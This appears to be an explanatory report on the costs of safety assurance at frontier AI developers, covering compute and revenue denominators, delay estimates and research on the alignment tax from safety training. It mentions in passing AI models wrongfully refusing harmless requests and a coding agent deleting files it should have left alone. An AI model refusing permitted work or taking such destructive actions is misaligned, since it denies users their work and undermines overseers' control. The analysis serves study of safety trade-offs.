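# What Safety Assurance Costs Frontier AI Developers

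## What counts as a cost of safety, and how to compare different costs

Safety assurance is the work a developer does to make an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) model safe and to produce evidence that it is. It includes training the model to decline dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, testing what it can do, and complying with the law. All frontier developers do some of this work. These are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

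The cost of safety assurance matters because frontier AI developers compete. A developer can do this work and keep pace with its rivals if the work is cheap or earns back most of what it costs. When it is expensive, each developer has a reason to skimp, because it expects rivals to gain from its caution. Researchers call this pattern race dynamics. Whether it occurs depends on assurance cost, which is the money, compute (processing by large numbers of specialised chips), model capability, sales and time that a developer gives up for safety assurance. It depends even more on net cost, which is assurance cost minus what the same work earns or saves.

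### How developers make and sell a frontier model

In pretraining, the first stage of building a frontier model, the developer gathers a very large body of text, code and images and trains a neural network to predict it piece by piece. This gives the model broad knowledge but does little to make it respond as users want. Safety work can start with the pretraining data. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives the example of filtering out child sexual abuse material.

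The developer next post-trains the model on sample answers, people's ratings of its answers, and tasks with checkable results, until it follows instructions and finishes useful work. During post-training, the developer also teaches the model to refuse requests for help with crimes.

The company then tests the model. Engineers measure how well it does its job. Safety staff run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, including whether it could help someone build a weapon. They also organise red teaming, in which people or other models try to make the system fail. If the results are bad, the company may train the model further. At release, the company decides who gets access and on what terms, and writes up the test results.

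Once the model is on sale, it runs each time a customer sends a request, a process engineers call inference. Developers often add filters, typically smaller models that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones, and they monitor use for abuse. A company pays for data filtering, refusal training and pre-release tests once per model, but a filter uses compute on every request, so its total cost grows with use.

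### Five kinds of cost

Assurance cost falls into five kinds: capability lost, compute used, money and staff, sales forgone, and time lost.

A model loses capability when safety training makes it worse at something useful, such as mathematics. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax (papers on reasoning models often call it the safety tax) and usually measure it in benchmark points. Filters, monitors, evaluations and safety research use compute. The usual measure for a safeguard is its overhead, the extra compute it uses as a percentage of the compute for the workload it covers. A filter with 5% overhead on chat traffic adds 5% to the compute for serving chat and nothing to the compute for training. Money and staff costs include salaries, outside testers and lawyers. A developer forgoes sales when its model or filter declines a harmless request (a wrongful refusal) or when the developer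 withholds a feature that customers would have bought. Delay cost is what a developer loses by training or releasing a model later than it could have.

These kinds of cost overlap, so adding them up counts some costs twice. When a safety team uses an hour of chip time for red teaming, the company spends money if it rents an extra chip, loses sales if it takes the chip from customers, and loses time on the next model if it takes the chip from the researchers building it. The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. Anthropic also states that demand for compute has historically exceeded its capacity. In a company like that, the cost of safety compute is nearly always the other use it displaces.

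Spending and compute use can also diverge. Casper and colleagues point out that training data written by people is expensive but uses almost no compute, while machine-generated data is cheap but uses a lot. The same goes for red teaming, which a developer can pay people to do or automate using compute. A figure for money or compute alone can therefore leave out most of the resources used.

### Baseline, joint products and the margin

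The cost of safety is the amount a developer spends beyond what it would have spent if it cared only about profit. Nobody observes that amount directly. If a developer spends $100 million testing a model before release, the whole sum is unlikely to be a cost of safety, because a company that cared only about profit would also pay something to avoid the business consequences of a harmful event. Anthropic warned investors that such an event could bring lawsuits and regulatory action and drive customers away, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026).

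The cost of safety can look large or almost disappear, depending on the baseline. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a legal duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Much of its safety work costs nothing extra compared with what Anthropic would have done anyway, given that purpose, but a great deal compared with what the least careful competitor does. The competitor is the better baseline for studying racing, because the cost gap between the two companies is what the careful one could save by copying the other.

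Costs are harder to classify when the same work serves both safety and another purpose. Training on human ratings makes a model more helpful and also less likely to assist a criminal. A test that catches a coding agent deleting files it should have left alone finds a fault that is both a safety problem and an ordinary bug. Casper and colleagues faced this problem in deciding which development costs regulators should count when a law applies only above a certain spending or compute threshold. They would let developers exclude work done only to reduce risks to society, provided it does not also make the model more capable and the developer writes a justification that others can audit. They concede that the distinction is not always clear and that companies can pass off capability work as safety work.

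Their rule gives a sensible lower bound, since it leaves out everything with a mixed purpose. Counting every activity that has some safety benefit gives an upper bound. No accounting method can find the correct point in between, because the same payment bought both safety and something else. Companies' reports about themselves also need careful reading because companies write them for an audience. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that Anthropic was downplaying to investors its willingness to pay real costs for safety.

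Total and marginal costs also differ. Total cost is the cost of all of a developer's safety work compared with doing none. Marginal cost is the added cost of doing slightly more, or the saving from doing slightly less. It matters more for most decisions, since a company under pressure is more likely to drop one test than its whole safety programme. An evaluation that took a team six months to build may take a few days to run on the next model, so dropping it at that point would save only those few days.

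The marginal price of compute can also differ from its average price. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute at short notice in the third quarter of 2026, at prices well above those of its multi-year contracts. Any extra chips a safety team requested that quarter were in effect bought at the higher prices, so the company's average price understates what the request cost. The average price can also overstate the cost, because some of Anthropic's contracts may oblige it to pay for capacity it does not use, and running tests on idle chips adds almost nothing to the bill.

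When chips are scarce, the supplier's invoice understates the cost of using them for safety work, because the same chips could have earned revenue from customers. According to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026 and brought in $16.28 billion, or almost $7 of revenue for each dollar spent. Moving a dollar's worth of chips from customers to safety work could therefore lose several dollars of sales. The loss is probably smaller than this average implies, since a company short of chips would turn away its least valuable traffic first.

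### Company accounts as denominators

A cost in dollars is hard to interpret without a figure to compare it with, such as revenue. Anthropic's public accounts are the fullest of any frontier developer's because in October 2026 it filed an S-1, the registration statement that US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic reported revenue of $16.286 billion and compute and infrastructure expense of $8.945 billion, or 55% of revenue (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*). Most of the compute went to research and development (R&D), and less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

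Anyone using a financial figure as a denominator should first check what it covers. R&D World puts Anthropic's total R&D expense for the half-year at $9.74 billion. Kahn attributes what is evidently the same sum to computing and infrastructure for research. That cannot be right, because the sum exceeds the company's entire compute bill, so it must include salaries and other research expenses. The net loss of $80.7 billion for the same period is useless as a denominator, because $72.4 billion of it came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments as the company's valuation rose.

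Ratios also change quickly. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post on the filing, calculates that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Over those five quarters, a safety programme that took a steady 5% of compute would have fallen from about 12.6% of revenue to 2.4% without anyone cutting it. Compute then rose to 58% of revenue in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026).

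The largest numbers in the filing are commitments to buy compute, and readers of the same October document arrived at very different totals. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) counts $542 billion to $567 billion, while Parekh counts about $800 billion. Much of the difference seems to come from whether the writer included chip leases. By the November 10 amendment, the company itself put the total at $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Only $70.7 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, so comparing one year's safety spending with the full total would give a tiny, meaningless percentage.

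OpenAI has published no comparable filing, but the journalist Ed Zitron made its audited 2025 accounts public, and the Financial Times verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that the accounts show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier. Because costs were 2.6 times revenue, any safety expense is 2.6 times as large a share of OpenAI's revenue as of its costs.

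Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI spending, found in February 2026 that compute makes up most of the expenses of the three companies it could examine. It estimated that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, of which 70% was compute ($4.1 billion for R&D and $2.7 billion for inference). Its figures for two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, give shares of 57% and 62%. The Anthropic estimate is based on press reports, and Epoch AI calls it somewhat speculative, though the revenue it assumed ($4.5 billion) was close to the $4.6 billion Anthropic later filed. Anthropic's filed accounts for the first half of 2026 imply a lower compute share, about 53% of operating expenses. At these shares, a safeguard that added 10% to all of a developer's compute would add roughly 5% to 7% to its total costs.

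### One training run or a year's spending

In news reports and laws, the cost of training a model usually means the cost of the final training run, which produces the model a company releases. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated this cost for 45 models and found that it had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. The paper projected that, at that rate, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Its method spreads the purchase price of the chips over their working life and adds the cost of electricity. Pricing the same runs at cloud rental rates gave similar growth but costs about twice as high. For four models, the paper also estimated the whole cost of development, including experiments and researchers' pay. Hardware accounted for 47–67% of that cost, R&D staff for 29–49%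 and energy for 2–6%.

The final training run is a small part of what a developer spends on research. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which about $500 million, or 9.6%, went to the final runs of the models it released. The rest paid for smaller trial runs, machine-generated training data, basic research and models it never released. The share was 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. The sample is only three companies and the error margins are wide, but final runs accounted for less than a quarter of the spending at each company.

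Leaving out some of a project's costs can greatly overstate the share spent on safety. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3, a model with a widely quoted training budget of $6 million. That figure excludes the compute that went into DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model whose outputs were partly used to train V3. A safety test costing $600,000 would be 10% of the quoted budget but a far smaller share of the project's full cost.

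To see the effect on a percentage, take an imaginary safety programme that costs $50 million.

| Denominator | Size | $50 million as a share | Source of the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's final training runs, 2024 | about $0.5 billion | 10% | Denain and Wu |
| OpenAI's R&D compute, 2024 | about $5 billion | 1% | Denain and Wu |
| Anthropic's compute, first half of 2026 | $8.945 billion | 0.56% | EconoTimes |
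| Anthropic's revenue, first half of 2026 | $16.286 billion | 0.31% | EconoTimes |
| OpenAI's total costs, 2025 | $34 billion | 0.15% | Cape Fear Advisors |
| Anthropic's commitments to 2045 | $900.9 billion | 0.006% | EconoTimes |

The percentages in the first two rows differ by a factor of ten, though both are for the same company in the same year. The first row also covers several models, so the percentage would be even higher against a single run. R&D compute is the right denominator for asking whether safety work slows a developer down, while revenue or total cost suits the question of whether the developer can afford it. The cost of a final training run is not suited to either question, but it can be useful for comparing the cost of testing a model with the cost of training it.

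Even a share of compute spending differs from a share of the calculations performed. Denain and Wu note that research uses chips less fully than a final training run does, because experiments fail, wait for one another and need debugging. A dollar of research compute therefore buys fewer calculations than a dollar of final training.

### Turning compute into time

Developers who fear a rival care about delays, so it helps to convert lost compute into lost time. This requires an assumption about how much the pace of research depends on compute. Gan assumes that pace is proportional to research compute raised to a power ε between 0 and 1, so a developer that gives up a fraction f of its research compute slows to (1 − f)^ε of its previous pace.

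In his numerical examples, Gan assumes that ε is 1/2, which makes pace proportional to the square root of compute. He offers no measurement to support this value. If safety work takes 6% of research compute, roughly the share he cites for Anthropic in one week of 2026, pace falls to the square root of 0.94, or about 0.97, of its full rate. Research then runs about 3% slower, and the developer loses about 11 days of progress over a year. When f is small, the slowdown is about ε times f.

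| Research compute given up | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.75 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 6 days | 11 days | 17 days | 22 days |
| 20% | 20 days | 39 days | 56 days | 73 days |
| 50% | 58 days | 107 days | 148 days | 183 days |

*Days of progress lost per year, calculated from the formula above.*

ε is low at a company where good ideas are scarce and extra chips help little. At ε = 1, every experiment is held up by a shortage of chips, and a 6% cut in compute cuts progress by 6%. Where AI models do much of the research, as in Gan's model, compute provides labour as well as experiments, which would plausibly raise ε. The 11 days is only the middle of a range from about 6 to 22 days.

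The table also assumes that the safety compute is taken from research and contributes nothing to it. If the compute is taken from serving customers instead, research isn't delayed, but the developer loses sales. If the safety work also improves the model, the delay is shorter.

Growth in compute also shortens the delay, because a developer that has fallen behind does its later work with more chips than it would have had on the original schedule. In Gan's main scenario, a developer at full speed takes 18 months to get from one capability milestone to another, and its compute doubles every six months. If it halves its research share, it arrives 4.1 months late, compared with 7.5 months if its stock of chips were fixed. By the same equations, a 6% cut causes a delay of about 11 days over the whole 18 months, compared with 17 days if compute didn't grow.

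## How much capability safety training removes

*SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, defines the alignment tax as the drop in a model's score after safety training. The change in score is J(θ) − J(θ₀), where J(θ₀) is the score before training and J(θ) is the score afterwards. The tax is the size of that change when it is negative, and zero otherwise. For example, a model that falls from 80% to 77% has a tax of three percentage points.

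The definition doesn't specify which tasks to test or which training counts as safety training. Published figures range from zero to more than 30 points, partly because researchers have made these choices differently.

### The first measurements

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), an Anthropic paper, provides an early measurement. It treats lost capability as a general concern about alignment and tests for it with a very mild intervention. The researchers placed a 4,600-word text before each request, containing 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. They tested models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. On two Python programming tests, the text lowered the small models' scores and raised those of the two largest. On Lambada, a word-prediction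 test, it slightly lowered scores for models of every size, but changing the question format affected scores much more. Askell and colleagues warned that stronger interventions might reduce capability more.

OpenAI reported a much larger loss about three months later. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company turned its model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's own answers. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict those rankings, and OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Scores on several public language benchmarks fell. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing text from GPT-3's original pretraining data into the RLHF stage.

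| Benchmark | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

*Scores out of 100 for the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few worked examples in each prompt.*

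Mixing in the old text restored less of the lost capability when the prompt contained no worked examples. The DROP score then fell from 27.5 to 13.1 and recovered only to 15.2. The mixing also doubled the training time of the RLHF stage, so OpenAI reduced the capability loss by using more compute. Even so, the whole stage used only about 1.6% of the compute of GPT-3's pretraining.

These figures don't isolate how much capability safety training removes. The training aimed mostly at following instructions, and Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT would still answer some harmful requests because they had prioritized helpfulness in the training data. The benchmark losses also didn't make InstructGPT a worse product. Contractors preferred the large InstructGPT model's answers over GPT-3's 85% of the time, and only about 18% of customer requests were for classification and question answering,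 the tasks that public benchmarks covered best. The losses still matter for race dynamics. OpenAI was concerned that developers might not adopt a technique that greatly reduced capability, which would leave the more capable models unaligned.

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) measured how a model's capabilities changed during RLHF. The baseline was OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned to follow instructions. In each round of RLHF, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best answer to each, and the model trained on those answers. Over ten rounds, the reward rose while reading comprehension and translation scores kept falling. Common-sense scores rose at first and then fell too. Stopping early preserved some benchmark performance but gave up some reward, so a developer using this method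 has to trade one against the other.

The paper plots those curves and gives exact scores for Zephyr-7B-β, a 7-billion-parameter chat model that other developers had trained on preference data. Blending the model's weights with its weights from before that training raised its reading score from 37.5 to 38.9, its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2, and its common-sense score from 66.3 to 66.6. The gains suggest that preference training had lowered this model's scores by roughly a point on some tasks and barely at all on others. This estimate is rough because blending two models can itself improve scores. GPT-4 also rated the blended model's answers slightly higher.

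### Safety training for reasoning models

The largest reported losses come from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified version of how developers build these models. Developers train an ordinary chat model to reason, then train it to refuse harmful requests. The researchers took three open models that other groups had already trained to reason and added only the safety training. These models, s1.1-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and LIMO-32B, all started from the same 32-billion-parameter chat model, Qwen-32B-instruct.

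The order matters because reasoning training had undone much of the chat model's existing safety. The researchers asked each model 1,000 harmful questions. The harmful score, the percentage of answers that a classifier labeled harmful, was 16.7 for the original chat model and 60.4 for s1.1-32B.

They then tried to restore safety with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. They used two sets of 1,000 examples and trained on each for five passes. In the DirectRefusal set, every harmful question is paired with the same short thought, "I should not answer this question!", and a refusal. In the SafeChain set, a DeepSeek reasoning model wrote a long chain of thought for each question, considering what the user might want and what harm could follow before answering.

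| Version of s1.1-32B | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

*All figures are percentages. AIME24 and MATH500 are mathematics tests, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.*

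Safety training with DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered the model's scores by 26.7 points on AIME24, 23.2 on GPQA and 42.8 on MATH500. The model then scored lower on all three tests than the chat model had before it was trained to reason. Safety training with SafeChain lowered scores on the same tests by 10.0, 7.1 and 4.2 points, and the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions.

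The SafeChain losses are small enough that chance could have affected them. AIME24 has 30 problems, so a loss of ten points means three more wrong answers. GPQA has 198 questions, which gives any single score a standard error of about 3.5 points. Scores fell on all three tests, so the loss is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The DirectRefusal losses are far too large to be noise.

The other two models showed the same pattern on GPQA, the only reasoning test that Huang and colleagues report for them. DirectRefusal lowered each model's score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's score by one point, possibly because a related DeepSeek model had written the examples. LIMO-32B lost eight points with SafeChain, and its harmful score rose from 29.5 to 30.5. Huang and colleagues conclude that there seems to be an unavoidable trade-off between safety and reasoning in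 this kind of pipeline. The LIMO result fits that conclusion poorly, because the model lost accuracy without becoming safer. At least some of the damage seems to come from the way the model was retrained, regardless of what the examples taught.

In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on a smaller model, s1.1-7B, and found even larger losses. Average accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 57.8% to 18.5% after training on DirectRefusal. Training on two other safety datasets, STAR-1 and R1-ACT, lowered it to 40.7% and 21.1% respectively.

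### Why scores fall

One explanation is forgetting. Training changes a model's weights to fit new examples, and if none of those examples involve translation, the weights that support translation can drift. The InstructGPT result supports this explanation, since training on old text as well brought most of the scores back. However, the model may keep more of its knowledge than "forgetting" suggests. DirectRefusal training took about ten minutes on eight chips, which seems very little training to erase skills that took far longer to build. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how language models fail safety tests, discusses evidence that some post-training changes refusals more readily than it changes underlying knowledge and reasoning. The survey cautions that this evidence covers only selected models and does not show that core reasoning stays intact.

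Interference is a related explanation. The same weights serve many tasks, so an update that makes refusals more likely can also disturb the calculations behind a proof. If so, capability training should also damage safety. Reasoning training did raise the harmful scores of all three models that Huang and colleagues tested. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) studies this reverse effect in small, already safety-trained chat models, using 10,000 reasoning examples with no harmful content.

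A third possible explanation is specific to reasoning models. A model trained a thousand times on a six-word thought may learn to think briefly about everything, including mathematics. This would explain why DirectRefusal reduced s1.1-32B's accuracy by more than four times as much as SafeChain did. But it can't be the full explanation, because R1-ACT trains the model to work through the problem, assess the harm and then decide on a response, yet it reduced s1.1-7B's accuracy by nearly as much as DirectRefusal did.

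Xie and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to training the model on safety examples written by people or other models, which pulls it away from how it normally writes. When s1.1-7B first rephrased the DirectRefusal examples in its own words, its accuracy after training was 48.7% instead of 18.5%. This is good evidence that wording matters a great deal, but it doesn't rule out an effect from the examples' short thoughts, because rephrasing could also have made them longer.

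Some of the measured loss may come from how the tests were run. Before any safety training, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, while an ordinary chat model of the same size scored 57.4%. The researchers capped each response at 5,000 tokens (fragments of words), and a reasoning model that reaches the cap before answering gets no credit, even if it knows the answer. Safety training that changes how long a model thinks or how it formats its answer could change its score without changing its ability much.

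### A geometric account of the tax

These experiments all measure the alignment tax after safety training. *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, March 2026) proposes a theory that would predict it beforehand. As a model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with d dimensions, often several thousand. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this space and that each capability, such as translation, corresponds to another. Training shifts the point. A shift along the safety direction makes the model safer, and a shift against a capability's direction makes the model worse at that task.

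The tax then depends on the angle α between the two directions. Young defines the tax rate τ for a single capability as cos²α. For many capabilities, τ is the squared length of the part of the safety direction that lies within the space the capabilities span. It ranges from 0, where safety and capability do not overlap, to 1, where the overlap is complete.

Training can move the model only a limited distance, B, because developers penalise large departures from the original model. With that limit, the largest safety gain ΔS available for a given capability change ΔC is

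ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²).

Setting ΔC to zero gives the safety gain possible without losing capability, B sin α, which equals B√(1 − τ). The table lists this gain for several values of α.

| Angle α | Tax rate τ | Capability lost when training maximises safety | Safety gain available with no capability loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | none | 100% of maximum |
| 100° | 0.03 | 0.17 B | 98% |
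| 120° | 0.25 | 0.50 B | 87% |
| 150° | 0.75 | 0.87 B | 50% |
| 180° | 1 | B | none |

*Calculated from Young's equations.*

In the 120° row, training that pursues safety alone would damage the capability considerably, but a developer could avoid all of that damage by giving up 13% of the possible safety gain. The theory therefore implies that most of a large tax comes from careless training, unless the safety and capability directions are almost opposite.

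The tax rate is a flawed measure of harm because squaring the cosine discards its sign. The tax rate is 0.25 at both 60° and 120°, but at 60° a push for safety would improve the capability. Young describes an angle of 0° as the case where any safety gain requires a capability loss, yet by the paper's own equations the two would rise together. They conflict only when the angle is above 90°. Anyone using the tax rate to forecast a loss would have to check the sign of the cosine first.

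Young derives several testable predictions. A developer should be able to measure the directions before safety training and rank tasks by how much performance on each will fall. Blending old and new weights in different proportions at different layers should work best when the angles vary a lot between layers. The most surprising prediction is that when two safety goals pull a capability in opposite directions, holding that capability fixed should make the goals easier to reach together.

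Young's most important prediction for frontier developers is that part of the tax shrinks as models get larger. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so unrelated concepts overlap slightly. Young shows that, if this crowding is random, it adds about m′/d to the tax rate, where m′ is the number of capabilities that overlap with safety only by accident and d is the number of dimensions. With 100 such capabilities, crowding would add about 2.4% in a model with 4,096 dimensions and 0.6% in one with 16,384. Overlap that comes from the tasks themselves would remain. Young therefore expects the tax on arithmetic and translation to shrink with size, but the tax on chemistry and persuasive writing to persist, because the same knowledge in those areas serves both harmless and harmful ends. If that is right, the mathematics tests that researchers have used to measure the tax miss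 most of what remains in frontier models.

The paper contains no experiments. It cites Huang and colleagues as evidence that reasoning suffers more than other capabilities, but they tested no other capabilities. The theory describes small shifts and average behaviour, so it may not apply to training that cuts a model's MATH500 score from 81.4% to 10.2%, as DirectRefusal did in Xie and colleagues' experiment. Young adds that the tax is probably higher for safety that must withstand deliberate attack, which is the kind frontier developers need.

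### What the results imply for frontier models

The experiments on reasoning models probably overstate how much capability a frontier developer loses. Researchers train a finished model on a thousand safety examples and nothing else, then measure how much worse it performs. A developer that saw a 31-point drop would change the training before release. It could mix reasoning problems into the safety stage, as DeepSeek did. DeepSeek's report on R1, which Huang and colleagues quote, describes a final stage meant to improve harmlessness while "simultaneously refining its reasoning capabilities". DeepSeek used reinforcement learning for that stage, and Huang and colleagues say their findings may not apply to it. The experiments also used more safety examples than necessary, since Xie and colleagues found that ten were enough to produce effective refusals.

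Larger models don't necessarily lose less capability to safety training. In Askell and colleagues' tests, large models lost less than small ones, but the intervention was only a piece of text in the prompt. In the InstructGPT results with worked examples, RLHF without the remedy hurt the largest model most on all four benchmarks in the table above. On SQuADv2, the 175-billion-parameter model lost 17.8 points, while the 1.3-billion-parameter model lost 10.8. OpenAI had less compute available for tuning the largest model's training, which may account for some of the gap.

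The experiments could also understate the tax. Frontier developers train against a wider range of misuse than a thousand plainly harmful questions, and they try to make refusals hold up against determined attackers. The damage may then appear in borderline areas such as biology and computer security, or as wrongful refusals, neither of which a mathematics benchmark would measure. A developer can also keep safety training from lowering benchmark scores by spending more compute and engineers' time, which the scores don't reflect, as OpenAI did when it doubled the length of the RLHF stage.

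To measure how much capability safety training removes, a developer would need to compare its released model with a second model built from the same pretrained network with the same post-training, but without the safety examples and safety rewards. The second model should get an equal amount of other training in their place, and engineers should tune both models with equal care. The developer would also have to specify what safety training it left out, which is hard when it uses the same human ratings to train both helpfulness and caution. Developers rarely publish such a comparison. Comparing a released model with its raw pretrained version isn't enough, since the raw version can't follow instructions reliably and most of the difference has nothing to do with safety.

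The tests would have to be large. If both models score about 80%, the true tax is one point, and the two sets of results are independent, it would take roughly 13,000 questions per model for a one-point difference to equal two standard errors. Giving both models the same questions reduces that number, but differences between training runs add uncertainty, so the developer should train each version more than once. The tests should cover chemistry, security and long autonomous tasks as well as mathematics, use identical time and token limits, and count refusals separately from wrong answers. They should also measure how much safer the trained model is, because a zero tax could simply mean that the safety training did very little. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends measuring capability and safety together rather than assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

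A developer could convert the result into time to compare it with other assurance costs. If safety training lowers a model's score by one point on a test where the company's models improve by two points a month, the loss equals about two weeks of progress. Reporting that figure for each task would show whether safety training reduces the capabilities that customers pay for.

Such a comparison would be expensive because the developer would have to repeat much of the post-training, at least once, for a twin model it could never sell. The twin would be a frontier model that readily helps with dangerous requests, so the developer would have to guard it closely or delete it after testing.

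## How far better training methods reduce the loss

The largest losses described so far came from the crude method of training a finished reasoning model to copy about a thousand refusals. Newer methods change the text the model copies, reward it for good answers instead, or limit how its weights can change. The best of them reduce the average loss on mathematics, coding and knowledge tests to a few points or less, although they can lead to more wrongful refusals or longer training.

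### Safety examples in the model's own words

Xie and colleagues call their remedy distribution-grounded refinement. Before training, they ask the model to rewrite the chain of thought and the final answer of each safety example in its own words. If a rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens or comments on the task instead of doing it, a filter rejects it and they keep the original text. They then train the model on the resulting set in the ordinary way.

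| Model | Safety training | Reasoning accuracy | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | None | 57.8 | 38.3 |
| s1.1-7B | DirectRefusal, original wording | 18.5 | 99.5 |
| s1.1-7B | DirectRefusal, rewritten | 48.7 | 96.3 |
| s1.1-32B | None | 68.4 | 27.6 |
| s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal, original wording | 47.0 | 97.0 |
| s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal, rewritten | 60.1 | 93.9 |

*Percentages. Reasoning is an average of four tests, one of which differs between the two models. The safety score is the average share of safe responses on three sets of harmful requests.*

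Rewriting still left a loss of about nine points in the smaller model and eight in the larger one. It also reduced safety slightly, mostly on disguised harmful requests, where the larger model scored 82.0% with the rewritten examples and 91.6% with the originals. The benefit also depends on the dataset. Rewriting recovered only 3.4 points on STAR-1, whose examples contain carefully filtered reasoning about safety policy.

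A further test supports the idea that unfamiliar wording causes much of the loss. Xie and colleagues kept the number of examples at 600 and increased the share that was rewritten from 0% to 100%. Reasoning accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%.

Even rewritten examples are fixed text, which may differ from what the model would write at a given point in training. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had the model write new answers throughout training. A frozen copy of the same model, given an extra instruction that steered it towards refusing harmful requests, computed its own probabilities for each token of those answers. Training moved the model's probabilities towards the copy's, so almost nothing changed where the two already agreed.

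In a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the disagreement peaked within the first 10 tokens of an answer and faded after about 30. Those opening words largely determine whether the model complies. Across five models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the method gave a better combination of safety and reasoning than the approach of *ThinkSafe* (2026), which trains a model on fixed answers it wrote itself.

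Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *EOPSA* that about 8% of tokens accounted for over 80% of the disagreement, and that 71% of those tokens had nothing to do with safety. Many were punctuation, function words or changes of phrasing. Their version trains on about 2% of tokens, and they report that it improves both safety and reasoning more than training on all of them, in models of up to 32 billion parameters. This would explain why training a model to copy whole refusals does so much damage, since most of what it learns would be someone else's style.

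Generating fresh answers during training takes time. *EOPSA* halves that work by cutting answers short. On one small model, *ThinkSafe* comes close to the results of training with fresh answers and takes much less time.

### Rewards for safety and reasoning together

Reinforcement learning avoids copying, because the model learns from scores on its own answers. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewards four things on harmful prompts: reasoning that assesses the danger, an absence of harmful content, agreement between the reasoning and the answer, and useful safe advice. The paper uses the word "verifiable" loosely for these rewards, since the grader is OpenAI's GPT-4o working from written guidelines. The mathematics and coding rewards are easier to check, because a program can compare the answer with a known solution or run the code.

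The model trains on safety and reasoning prompts in the same batch. Each batch yields a safety gradient g_s and a reasoning gradient g_r, which describe how the weights should change to improve each objective. If the two point in conflicting directions (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ < 0), the method removes the conflicting part of the safety gradient:

g̃_s = g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) g_r.

This applies Young's geometric argument. The protection holds only for small steps and only for the kinds of reasoning in the training mix.

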